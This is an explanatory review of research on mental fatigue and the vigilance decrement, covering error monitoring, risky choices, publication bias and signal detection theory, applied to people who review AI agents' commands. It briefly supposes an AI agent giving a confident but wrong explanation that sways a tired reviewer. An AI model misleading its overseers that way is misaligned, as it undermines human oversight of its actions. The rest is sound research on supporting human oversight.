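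A later experiment with a comparison group also found the weaker brain signal. In *Sustained Attention is Associated with Error Processing Impairment* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2015), 20 people did an extra hour of a monotonous reaction test, and their brains responded less to errors than those of 21 people who skipped it. Results for the conflict between a letter's position and the correct hand are less consistent. In Boksem's experiment, this conflict caused no more trouble at the end than at the start. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection* (Möckel, Beste and Wascher, 2015), people did the same kind of task for more than three hours and seemed to get worse at resolving the conflict, but the paper concluded that fatigue could not explain all of the changes over the session.

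These are all slips in carrying out an intended action, which people recognise within a second. An overseer who approves the wrong command because she misunderstood it has no such immediate sense of error, whether or not she is tired.

### Less consistent choices

Approving an action also means deciding how much risk to accept. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015) tested whether fatigue changes how people make such decisions. Students first made several hundred choices between a certain sum and a gamble, some involving gains and others losses. One group then did the 2-back task for 60 to 90 minutes, while the other watched a nature series or Disney films. Afterwards everyone made the choices again, knowing that the researchers would pay out on a few of them, chosen at random. The analysis included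 47 tired students and 25 rested ones.

On average, fatigue made the students neither more cautious nor more reckless, which agrees with the lottery choices in Wiehler's six-hour experiment. Fatigue also did not lead them to stop calculating what each gamble was worth and go by the probability of winning, which they could read off a pie chart. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues had expected this shift.

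The tired students' first set of choices predicted their second less well than the rested students' did. If everyone keeps the same position relative to the others, from the most cautious to the least, the correlation between the two sets is 1. For gambles involving gains, it was 0.94 among the rested students and 0.56 among the tired ones. For losses, it was 0.74 and 0.32. Some tired students had become more cautious and others less so, and the changes cancelled out in the average. If overseers behave in the same way, a company could see its reviewers refuse as many commands in the afternoon as in the morning and miss that the same reviewer now allows some commands she used to refuse, and refuses others she used to allow.

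This result is tentative and needs confirming. The researchers noticed the pattern only after their planned analyses had found nothing. Five of the ten comparisons they then made were statistically significant, but only one would have remained so after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. They could not calculate the measure of caution for students who nearly always chose the same kind of option, so the figure of 0.94 comes from about 14 people. They randomly assigned only the first 44 students to the two groups, then added 32 more, all to a longer version of the tiring condition. Finally, students who reported a larger increase in fatigue did not change their choices more than the others.

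### Small experiments and missing results

Most of the experiments on attention and errors had fewer than twenty participants. Small experiments can mislead even if each team reports its results honestly, because those that find no effect tend to stay unpublished. Research on sport shows how large this distortion can be.

*Mental Fatigue Might Be Not So Bad for Exercise Performance After All* (Holgado, Sanabria and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 studies of endurance exercise with 317 participants in total. Each person exercised once after at least 30 minutes of demanding mental work and once after something easier. *Correction* (Holgado, Sanabria and colleagues, 2021) fixed a few results that the researchers had entered with the wrong sign. In the corrected analysis, demanding mental work made performance worse by 0.53 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two sessions (95%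 confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), a medium-sized effect.

However, the smallest studies reported the largest effects, a pattern that selective publication would produce. Suppose the true effect is 0.14. With 13 people, roughly the average in these studies, a result has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Most teams would get a smaller result and might not publish it. The few that got a larger one by luck would publish it, so each published effect would be more than four times the true one. A reader who averaged the published studies would conclude that mental fatigue clearly harms exercise. To detect an effect of 0.14 reliably, a team would need about 400 people.

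When Holgado and colleagues adjusted for this kind of selection, their estimate fell from 0.53 to 0.14, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.46, which is compatible with no effect or a fairly substantial one. The adjustment relies on assumptions about which results go missing, and small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. But the fatigue explanation also fits poorly with the finding that more than an hour of mental work had a smaller effect (0.30) than 30 to 60 minutes (0.65), although this difference was not statistically significant.

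These figures are for cycling and do not carry over to oversight tasks such as reading code. However, the experiments on thinking share the weaknesses that produced these results. The experiments had only 15 or 19 volunteers, and recording thousands of responses from each volunteer makes that person's average precise but does not make up for the small number of people. The published effects, such as the rise in missed letters from 11.5% to 19.7%, are probably too high.

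The best-supported finding is that people come to dislike the task. The change is very large, and nearly every experiment finds it. Slightly slower and more uneven responses are also well supported, since different teams have found them with different tasks. The brain's weaker response to errors is similarly well supported, but its practical importance is unclear. Switching appears to become slightly slower. The evidence that fatigue reduces the ability to correct mistakes is weaker, because two similar experiments disagree. The evidence that it makes choices unstable is also weaker, because it comes from one unplanned analysis. Persisting with an outdated rule deserves a much larger test because it would matter a great deal to an overseer.

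### What effort and money can hide

Tired people can compensate for fatigue, so a small average effect on performance does not mean that they are fine. Students in a study by Mullette-Gillman and colleagues got about 85% of the 2-back task right in the fourth block and 87% in the seventh, while reporting increasing fatigue. Hard tasks may even protect performance. Mullette-Gillman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people maintained their performance for 30 minutes on the 2-back task but got worse on a much easier version, possibly because it made them sleepy.

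People also protect one part of their performance by sacrificing another. The women in Lorist's experiment kept their accuracy steady but responded about 22 milliseconds more slowly in the last half hour. The volunteers in *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task* instead sped up and made more errors, apparently to get the task over with. A manager who monitored only speed would have thought the second group was improving.

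Money can restore tired people's performance, at least for a while. In *Shifts in attention during mental fatigue* (2016), tired people largely ignored tempting distractions once the reward for the task went up, and their performance recovered even though they still felt very tired. Boksem's experiment shows that the recovery can be incomplete. After two hours, the volunteers learned that their results would now be compared with other people's and that the best performers would earn an extra €25. Their average response time dropped from 485 to 463 milliseconds, nearly back to where it had started, but their error rate hardly changed, going from 12.9% to 12.7%. According to *Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review of research on how people detect their mistakes, the habit of slowing down after an error returned to only about a third of its original strength.

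The average again combined people who responded differently. Ten of the nineteen mainly became faster and lost some accuracy, while the other nine mainly became more accurate. Almost nobody improved both, even though the message had asked for both. Boksem formed these very small groups after seeing the results, but an unpublished follow-up is consistent with this split. When the bonus depended more on accuracy than on speed, all the tired volunteers became more accurate and none became faster. Tired reviewers who are rewarded for clearing the queue may therefore work faster but miss more faults.

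## Whether mental fatigue has benefits

Psychologists have claimed that mental fatigue has three benefits: feeling tired is a useful signal that gets people to stop before they waste effort, tired people get better at picking up patterns they aren't deliberately trying to learn, and tiredness helps people solve puzzles and think of ideas. The feeling could be a useful signal even if tired people did everything worse, just as pain is useful to a runner with an injured ankle even though it doesn't make her faster.

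### A signal to stop

Borragán, Slama and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Fatigue Facilitates Procedural Sequence Learning*, mention in passing that fatigue is a useful signal that a person needs rest or a change of activity. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Concentrating on one task has a cost, whether that is the other things a person could be doing or some strain on the brain.
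2. People cannot work out this cost directly, so they need a feeling that rises and falls with it.
3. Fatigue is such a feeling. It grows during long or demanding work and fades after rest or a change of task.
4. People who act on the feeling end up better off than people who carry on regardless.

The argument that mental fatigue has benefits is strongest for someone who chooses her own work and bears the consequences. Suppose a researcher has spent four hours on a proof without making progress. Nothing in the proof shows her that it is hopeless, and if she didn't get tired, she might spend another ten hours on it. If she stops because she is tired, she loses little, since she can return to it tomorrow.

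It is less clear that fatigue tracks the downsides of continuing. In Wiehler's six-hour experiment, the hard group's choices shifted, but the group felt no more tired than the easy group. *Ego depletion improves insight* (DeCaro and Van Stockum, 2018) describes a theory that people who have just exerted self-control withhold effort because their attention shifts towards chances for gratification and away from signs that they are falling short of their own standards. Fatigue would then also be a poor guide because it would push people towards whatever is more enjoyable, which may not be more valuable.

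This matters most when the dull task is the important one. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and allowing it would cost a company $500,000. If a reviewer catches every dangerous command she reads, reading a command is worth $500 on average, which is probably far more than anything else she could do in that minute. But if she reads 300 commands a week, the chance that none of them is dangerous is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. So in roughly three weeks out of four, her experience suggests that the work is pointless. If her tiredness depends on how rewarding the work has recently been, she will want to stop in those weeks just as much as if every command were harmless.

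Her tiredness may still be a good reason to hand over to a colleague, but it doesn't justify approving the next command without reading it.

### Learning without trying

People can learn a pattern without realising there is one. Some psychologists think cognitive control interferes with this kind of learning, because people who concentrate hard look for rules and try to memorise them. If fatigue weakens control, it might help people learn this way.

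Borragán and colleagues tested this with 23 young adults, who did the 2-back task for 16 minutes on each of two days. Digits appeared between the letters, and participants had to classify them as odd or even. On one day, the task ran at the fastest pace at which that person could stay above 85% correct. On the other, each item stayed on the screen 50% longer. Fatigue ratings rose by 2.7 points after the fast version and 1.2 points after the slow one.

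Next, people had to touch a drawing of a car as quickly as they could each time it appeared in a corner of a touch screen. In six of the eight blocks, the car's positions followed a repeating sequence of 12 that people had not been told about. In the other two, the order was close to random. People responded to the repeating sequence in 487 milliseconds on average after the fast version and 497 after the slow one, compared with 556 and 557 in the random blocks. Tiredness had not made people faster in general, but they seemed to benefit slightly more from the hidden sequence.

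The slow version was a better control than a film, but the advantage after the fast version was only 10 milliseconds and barely reached statistical significance. The analysis also combined the beginning and end of each session. If tired people had learned the sequence better, their advantage should have grown with practice, and Borragán and colleagues do not report that it did.

Later experiments used the same tiring task but tested a different kind of learning, so they are not exact replications. In Smalle, Daikoku and colleagues' *Unlocking adults' implicit statistical learning by cognitive depletion*, 60 people did the fast or slow version of the task before listening to a stream of made-up speech. The more tired group was better at recognising the "words" in it, particularly when they were unsure of their answers. Magnetic pulses that dampened activity in the left prefrontal cortex had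 a similar effect on another group of volunteers.

Smalle, Karantinou and Möttönen (2026), in *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning*, compared the same students when tired and when less tired. Fatigue helped only the 24 who had done well on tests of memory and of ignoring distractions. They got 75.2% correct when tired, up from 70.4% when less tired. The 19 who had done less well dropped from 76.3% to 71.9%, although this drop was not statistically significant. Averaged over all 43, the gain was less than one percentage point. When tired, the weaker group were also no longer more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Smalle and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning needs a minimum level of attention, and that fatigue may have pushed the weaker group below it.

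An experiment on physical skills contradicts the proposed explanation. In *The effects of fatigued working memory functions on hypothesis testing*, Hoskens, Uiga and colleagues (2022) wanted to tire people so that they would stop analysing their own movements. In a pilot study, volunteers did Borragán's task before putting golf balls. They felt more tired than people who had watched a nature documentary, but their working memory was no worse and they thought about their putting just as much.

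Hoskens and colleagues then devised a more physical task, in which people caught coloured table-tennis balls, let one colour go past, and called out the colour of the previous ball. This did impair working memory. But when the tired volunteers then played a version of shuffleboard, they changed their technique more often than a group that had done an easy version of the catching task. Brain recordings also suggested that they were analysing their shots more. Perhaps the results differed because a shuffleboard player has to work out how to move, while someone touching a car on a screen only has to know where it will be. Either way, tired people do not simply stop deliberating and let automatic learning take over.

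### Insight and new ideas

Concentration helps people ignore irrelevant thoughts, but in some puzzles the thought that seems irrelevant is the answer. A less focused person might then be more likely to find it. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Mareike Wieth and Rose Zacks, which Jarrett (2012) describes in *You’re most creative when you’re at your groggiest*. They gave 428 students three "insight" problems, in which the obvious approach fails, and three analytic problems that required step-by-step reasoning. In one insight problem, a prisoner escapes from a tower with a rope half as long as he needs, by dividing it in half and tying the halves together. (He splits it lengthwise.)

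The students took the test either between 8.30 and 9.30 in the morning or between 4 and 5.30 in the afternoon. A questionnaire had identified 195 of them as evening people and 28 as morning people. Those who took the test at their worse time of day solved the three insight problems 56%, 22% and 49% of the time, compared with 51%, 16% and 31% for those who took it at their better time. Most of the improvement came from the third problem. Time of day made no difference to the analytic problems. Students with no preference did no better in the morning, so the morning itself did not explain the result.

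These results are about time of day, not mental fatigue. Alertness rises and falls over 24 hours whether or not a person is working, and the pattern differs between morning and evening people. Evening people made up 87% of the students with a preference. Their worse time was first thing in the morning, when most of them had presumably done hardly any mental work. Those tested then may well have been sleepy, but they were probably less mentally fatigued than those tested after a day of classes, who solved fewer insight problems.

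The effect may also be limited to people with a clear preference for a time of day. *Examining the effects of time of day and sleep on generalization* reports no effect of time of day on the Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that links three others (such as "space" for "ship", "outer" and "crawl"). Most participants had no strong preference, but the evening session was also much later than Wieth and Zacks's, at 9 p.m.

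DeCaro and Van Stockum tried to produce the effect by tiring people. Their 70 students spent five minutes crossing out every letter "e" on a page. Half then did the same with a second page, while the other half had to follow a new rule and leave some of the e's alone. Everyone then tried to correct three false matchstick sums by moving a single match in each. In IV + IV = IV, for example, the solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign. The students who had to break the habit solved 30% of the problems, and the others solved 9%. In a second experiment with 124 students, the figures were 12% and 4% (p = 0.049).

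This evidence is weaker than it looks. All the sums had the same solution, so a student who thought of it once could solve all three. The 12% and 4% would result if about seven students in one group and three in the other solved every sum. Large replications have found that a few minutes of self-control has almost no effect on later tasks, so it would be surprising if it tripled the number of insights. When DeCaro and Van Stockum gave the second set of students a Stroop test after the puzzles, the two groups performed equally well.

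*The role of (dis)inhibition in creativity* (Radel, Davranche and colleagues, 2014) used a longer tiring task. Volunteers practised responding to a target while ignoring its position or the distracting symbols next to it, and one group faced much more of this interference than the other. That group was then worse at ignoring distractions in another task, but thought of more uses for everyday objects. In a further experiment, words only loosely related to a target also had more influence on how people responded to it. Radel and colleagues conclude that people have more ideas, and more original ones, when they are less able to inhibit their thoughts. But their tired volunteers did no better on the Remote Associates Test, which has one correct answer for each question. The tired volunteers might have listed more uses partly because they had lower standards for what to include.

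Camarda, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Do We Need Inhibitory Control to Be Creative?*, found the opposite when they asked people for ways to drop a hen's egg from 10 metres without breaking it. People who did a conflict-filled version of the Stroop test while thinking came up with fewer and less varied solutions than people who did an easier version. A simultaneous memory task had no such effect, so having a second task was not enough to explain the difference. Camarda and colleagues think people need to inhibit obvious ideas before they can find better ones. Both results could be right, because Camarda's volunteers did the Stroop test while they were thinking of ideas, whereas Radel's had already finished their tiring task. But together they make it hard to believe that weaker inhibition is good for ideas in general.

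### Catching errors and working with AI

None of these experiments asked anyone to catch a rare error, approve a proposed action or work with an AI system, so applying them to oversight involves some guesswork. Faster sequence learning seems unlikely to help, because Borragán's volunteers gained nothing in the random blocks, where they could not predict what came next. Similarly, an overseer could not use a learned pattern to predict a dangerous command after sixty harmless ones. Learning the rhythm of the prompts faster might even make an overseer approve them more automatically.

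Insight seems a more promising benefit at first, but fatigue may not improve the kind an overseer needs. She sometimes has to let go of a wrong assumption about what an agent is doing, such as that it is still fixing the display bug when it has moved on to the payment code. Van der Linden's tired card sorters kept using a rule after it had stopped working. Their task is closer to hers than a matchstick puzzle is, since she has to notice from new evidence that the situation has changed.

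An overseer also has to resist bad suggestions. Scientific American describes a version of the three-word puzzle with distracting words next to the clues. At their worse times of day, people solved fewer puzzles when those words were misleading. A confident but wrong explanation from an AI agent might affect a sleepy reviewer similarly. Reading an agent's commands involves both effortful analysis and suppressing distractions. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) reviewed this research and concluded that working at the wrong time of day most reliably impairs these two kinds of task.

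A bad idea does less harm when someone is brainstorming with an AI system. Radel's results suggest that she might come up with more ideas of her own when tired. But an AI system can supply a long list at any time, so her main contribution may be to choose the ideas that would succeed. Neither Radel's experiment nor Wieth and Zacks's suggests that being tired would help her do that.

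## Why detection declines during a long watch

During the Second World War, the crews of British patrol aircraft watched radar screens for faint blips that indicated German submarines. They missed more blips as a patrol went on, despite thorough training and an obvious reason to care. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the problem in 1943 and studied it in the laboratory. His experiments began the study of the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. A person monitoring the steps of an AI agent that nearly always behaves well faces the same difficulty.

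### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a plain white dial. A six-inch pointer moved around it one step a second and occasionally skipped a step, which watchers had to report. Shalev reports in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

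The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, then more gradually. People who took a break recovered fully. Later experiments found a similar curve, with at least half of the final loss in the first 15 minutes. But one person's performance rarely follows the smooth group average, according to a review of the field, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

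Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone call, which came an hour into the two-hour watch. The caller urged them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after the call. Others had a second display, which showed an aircraft entering a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth had warned them to expect more skips then. The display and warning made no difference to their detection. The call may therefore have worked because it broke the monotony, whatever its message. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class the call with the half-hour break as an interruption.

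### Sensitivity and reluctance to report

When a watcher reports fewer skips, either her sensitivity has dropped or her response criterion has risen, meaning she needs more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which Donald Broadbent helped bring into vigilance research in 1961, measures sensitivity and criterion separately.

In this theory, every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Signals give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the amounts overlap, so she has to set a threshold and report whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both come from her hit rate and false-alarm rate:

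d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(69%) is about 0.5, while z(16%) is about −1 and z(7%) is about −1.5. Suppose a watcher begins with 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and her hits later fall to 69%. What this means depends on her false alarms:

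| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if false alarms fall | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if false alarms stay the same | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If her false alarms fall to 7%, she can tell signals from harmless events as well as before and has only become more reluctant to report. If they stay at 16%, she has lost sensitivity. Her c also rises in that case, because signals now give less evidence on average, which lowers the midpoint while her threshold, the amount of evidence she wants before reporting, stays the same.

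The two cases need different remedies. A reluctant watcher could return to 84% hits if her employer persuaded her that misses matter more than false alarms, or that signals are more common than she thinks. A watcher who has lost sensitivity, with a d′ of 1.5, could reach 84% hits only by letting her false alarms rise to about 31%, roughly double what they were. Clearer signals, a slower pace or someone to take over would help her more than that advice.

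A third possibility, which the formulas cannot identify, is that the watcher sometimes stops attending to the display. Suppose her ability and threshold stay the same, but she spends a fifth of the time looking out of the window. Her hits and false alarms each fall by a fifth, to 67% and 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.35, as though she had become both less sensitive and more reluctant to report a signal. Klein and Feltmate trace this concern to 1963, when Jerison and Pickett suggested that watchers repeatedly decide whether to attend to the display at all.

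### What changes during a watch

Also in 1963, two teams applied signal detection theory to long watches and reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals, with no loss of sensitivity. J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity when people watched a clock hand that moved continuously except for occasional pauses.

To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He had volunteers listen for 45 minutes to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others a tone slightly louder than usual. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity declined only in the group that heard the faster pace and had to remember the usual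 loudness.

A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues then suggested that the loss of sensitivity was much more widespread. Sensitivity fell in most of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies. The average effect size was fairly large, at 0.71, and declines also appeared in tasks that did not rely on memory.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this conclusion in 2016 by pointing out that watchers in many experiments hardly ever raise a false alarm. Suppose someone sees 100 harmless events in each half of a watch and reports none of them. If she becomes more reluctant to report signals in the second half, her hits can fall from 84% to 69%, but her false alarms cannot fall below zero. Since z(0%) is infinite, researchers have to substitute a small percentage. If they use the same one for both halves, her d′ drops by 0.5, which looks exactly like a loss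 of sensitivity even though she has only become more reluctant to report.

Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included an equal number of other animal names, which were easier to mistake for targets than the household objects that made up the rest. Sensitivity seemed to fall over time when the researchers included every non-target word in the analysis. But when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive.

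Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for separating sensitivity from criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that Thomson's argument leaves out much of the older literature. They accept that measured losses of sensitivity can be artefacts, but think it is unjustified to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

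Newer experiments avoid part of the problem by varying how obvious the signal is. A watcher who has lost sensitivity has more trouble with borderline signals but still catches obvious ones. A watcher who has become reluctant to report signals needs a somewhat stronger one than before. A watcher whose mind has wandered misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

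Later studies mostly found that people became more reluctant to report a signal and had more lapses, but not that they lost sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 356 participants, who had to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a certain width. The marks appeared 40 times a minute against moving visual noise, a fast, difficult task chosen to make a loss of sensitivity more likely. Participants became more reluctant to say "yes", lapsed more often, and were less inclined to guess "yes" during a lapse. The evidence was decisively against any loss of sensitivity. The paper also reanalysed an earlier study that seemed to show a loss, and found that an unsuitable statistical model had produced that result.

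Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with a simpler method in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. People had to judge every image in a stream as "short" or "long" according to how long it stayed on the screen, so a missing answer indicated a lapse. Missing answers became more common, but they did not account for the growing reluctance to answer "long".

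Some evidence still suggests that sensitivity itself falls. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* includes a control group that did a monotonous task for 18 minutes without performance feedback. The group's d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes, a large drop. However, the study calculated d′ from hits and false alarms in the usual way, so lapses could have caused some of the drop. The three-hour letter experiment by Boksem and colleagues is stronger evidence, because false alarms rose while hits fell. Reluctance and lapses probably cause most of the decline in ordinary monitoring, but sensitivity may also fall when the work is long and visually demanding.

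### When signals are rare

Rare signals are easier to miss even in the first minute of a watch, when nobody is tired. This follows from the base rate. An observer who wants to be right as often as possible, and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, should set her criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of events that are signals and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose her d′ is 2. If half of all events are signals, the best c is 0 and she catches 84% of them. If one in ten is a signal, the best c is 1.1 and she catches 46%. If one in a hundred is a signal, as on Mackworth's clock, the best c is 2.3 and she catches only about 10%. Her eyesight and concentration are the same in all three cases. She misses more because weak evidence of something rare is usually a false alarm.

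The best c is lower if misses are worse than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c for one signal in a hundred is 0 again, and the observer should catch 84% of signals. But she would also report 16% of harmless events, or about 19 false alarms for every signal she catches. Few employers would tolerate that for long, and the observer would probably get tired of it too.

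Experiments confirm the direction of the effect. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report targets, which were rows with one disc slightly larger than the others. Targets appeared on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the group. Groups that saw targets more often had more hits and more false alarms, so they were more willing to report. Across all groups combined, people became somewhat less willing to report over time, especially when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not change.

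People also carry their expectations from one session to the next. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments in which people who had trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who had trained with rare ones, however common signals were in the later session. This suggests a reason for the decline unrelated to tiredness. Watchers may begin by expecting too many signals, perhaps because they were frequent in practice, and become more reluctant to report them as they learn the true rate. According to Klein and Feltmate, an analysis of 30 published studies supported this idea, finding that people at first reported more signals than there were, then moved closer to one report per signal.

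Learning that skips were rare cannot fully explain the decline, because Mackworth's watchers recovered after a half-hour break, when they would still have known this. But since learning can contribute, a drop in detection over the first half hour is poor evidence of fatigue by itself.

### Overload and underload

Researchers disagree about whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch, occurs because watching is too demanding or because it is not demanding enough. Watchers may need less to do in the first case and more in the second.

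According to *overload* theories, the continuous hard work of telling signals from harmless events drains limited mental resources that the watcher has no chance to restore. If so, a harder task should cause a steeper decline. Much of the evidence fits these theories. People describe watching as effortful, tiring and stressful, and they detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. In a 1963 experiment in which people watched three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal.

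But the National Academies chapter reports other experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A recent study also failed to support the theory. In *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, Curley, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge pairs of lines that appeared for 150 milliseconds. In one version, people compared the two lines with each other, and in the other they compared both with a remembered length. The researchers expected a larger decline in the memory version. Accuracy fell from 91% to 89% after the first quarter, with no detectable difference between the versions, and false alarms were more common in the version that did not require memory. Based on computer simulations, the researchers suggest that keeping the target length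 in mind helped people prepare for the next pair.

People daydream more as a watch goes on, which is another difficulty for overload theories. Daydreaming presumably draws on the same resources as watching, so if those resources ran out, people should daydream less over time, as Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) explain in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) found that daydreaming became more frequent as performance declined, even during short tasks.

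According to *underload* theories, watching is so monotonous that people begin to respond automatically or turn their attention to their own thoughts. A more interesting task or stronger motivation should therefore reduce the decline. In two studies, *Inattention over time-on-task* (2025) found that people increasingly turned to other media during a memory task and that their performance on it declined. Both changes were smaller among people who had received motivating instructions, which is hard to explain if the decline comes only from a depleted resource.

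Yet underload does not explain why the decline is often worse with a faster or more complicated display, which should relieve the monotony. The oldest underload theories, which attributed the decline to low arousal, also did not explain why such undemanding work feels so exhausting. According to later versions, the effort lies in repeatedly returning attention to the task. Motivation is also a limited explanation, since Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards improve performance only briefly.

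Several accounts combine the two views. The simplest is that people do best at a moderate workload, because too much work causes active fatigue and too little causes passive fatigue. In one experiment, detection declined at low and high workloads but held steady at an intermediate one, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result does not always replicate.

In the *resource-control* account, by contrast, the amount of mental resources stays constant. The mind tends to wander, so a watcher has to use cognitive control to keep enough attention on the display. As her control weakens, more attention goes to her own thoughts, which explains why she both daydreams more and detects less. The account does not explain well why control weakens. One study found no decline in control during a watch, and another found only a small correlation between the decline in control and the decline in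 detection.

Kurzban's opportunity-cost account could explain the decline, because a watcher gains little from attending to a display on which nothing happens. It also predicts that if she has two tasks, her performance on one may improve as the other gets worse, depending on which seems more worth her attention. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 students detect targets while doing a driving task for about 12 minutes. Changes in performance over time differed by task, measure and presentation rate. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, underload and opportunity cost each explain part of the pattern. They may be right, but three theories combined can fit almost any result, so the study only weakly supports each one.

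In *Advances in vigilance research*, which introduces a collection of new studies, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) say that no single theory yet fully explains the decrement. They expect more from models that combine attention, motivation and mind-wandering. The new studies lead them to favour motivation over depletion, which is reasonable, although Smilek also co-wrote the 2016 challenge to sensitivity loss.

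Whether any of this counts as mental fatigue depends partly on the definition. Mackworth's watchers improved as soon as the telephone rang. Such a quick recovery fits the ISO standard's description of a fatigue-like state rather than of mental fatigue itself, but tired people can also rouse themselves briefly.

### Seventeen air traffic controllers

Few studies follow professional monitors through their actual shifts. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* (Drogoul, Delwiche and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 licensed controllers who worked rotating day and night shifts. They took a three-minute reaction test, with a stimulus every three seconds, before a shift, during a break and after the shift. The analysis included 471 tests.

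The controllers responded more slowly after their shifts than before and had more lapses, defined as responses slower than half a second. Misses, defined as responses slower than one second, remained rare and did not increase significantly. Drogoul and colleagues conclude that the controllers compensated for fatigue by giving up speed to preserve accuracy. The test did not measure false alarms, so it cannot show whether the controllers' sensitivity or criterion changed.

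The paper's discussion counts slower responses and more lapses at night among its confirmed predictions, but neither difference was statistically significant overall. Only the controllers' fastest responses changed reliably, slowing at the end of evening and night shifts. The controllers did feel much sleepier at night.

The 471 tests came from 17 people, and the reported statistics imply that only 14 had complete data for the main comparisons. A study of 14 people has a good chance of detecting a change only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or larger, so there could be a night effect too small for this study to find. A small increase in misses would be almost impossible to detect because they were so rare, yet it could matter a great deal in a control room.

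Drogoul and colleagues also compared the controllers with 36 volunteers who had been awake for 20 hours. Even before their shifts, the controllers reacted more slowly than the volunteers, which the researchers attribute to long-term fatigue from too little sleep. But the researchers did not measure how much the controllers had slept, and age may explain some of the difference, since reactions slow with age and the controllers averaged 42 years old and the volunteers 23. The study shows only that these controllers reacted more slowly after a shift than before it, for reasons that probably include both sleepiness and mental fatigue. It did not measure how well they controlled aircraft.

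### From the laboratory to real work

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers force people to stare at something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues respond that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work also detect less over time. However, they cite a study in which mammogram readers' sensitivity did not fall, and suggest that the readers tried harder because a miss could be fatal. That may be the reason, but reading mammograms differs from watching a clock in other ways too, for example because each image is a new problem.

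Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue the opposite, that human attention may have limits that motivation and training cannot remove. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. That interpretation is too strong, because partial eta squared leaves out other sources of variation, which can include stable differences between people. Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators can sometimes compensate with their knowledge of the system.

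The decline also depends on the kind of judgement. Most experiments ask people to detect a small difference in length, brightness or duration, whereas an overseer has to understand what she is looking at. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* examined a monitoring task that required thought. As time went on, people lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less, but their processing of the information became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, so observable performance changed only slightly.

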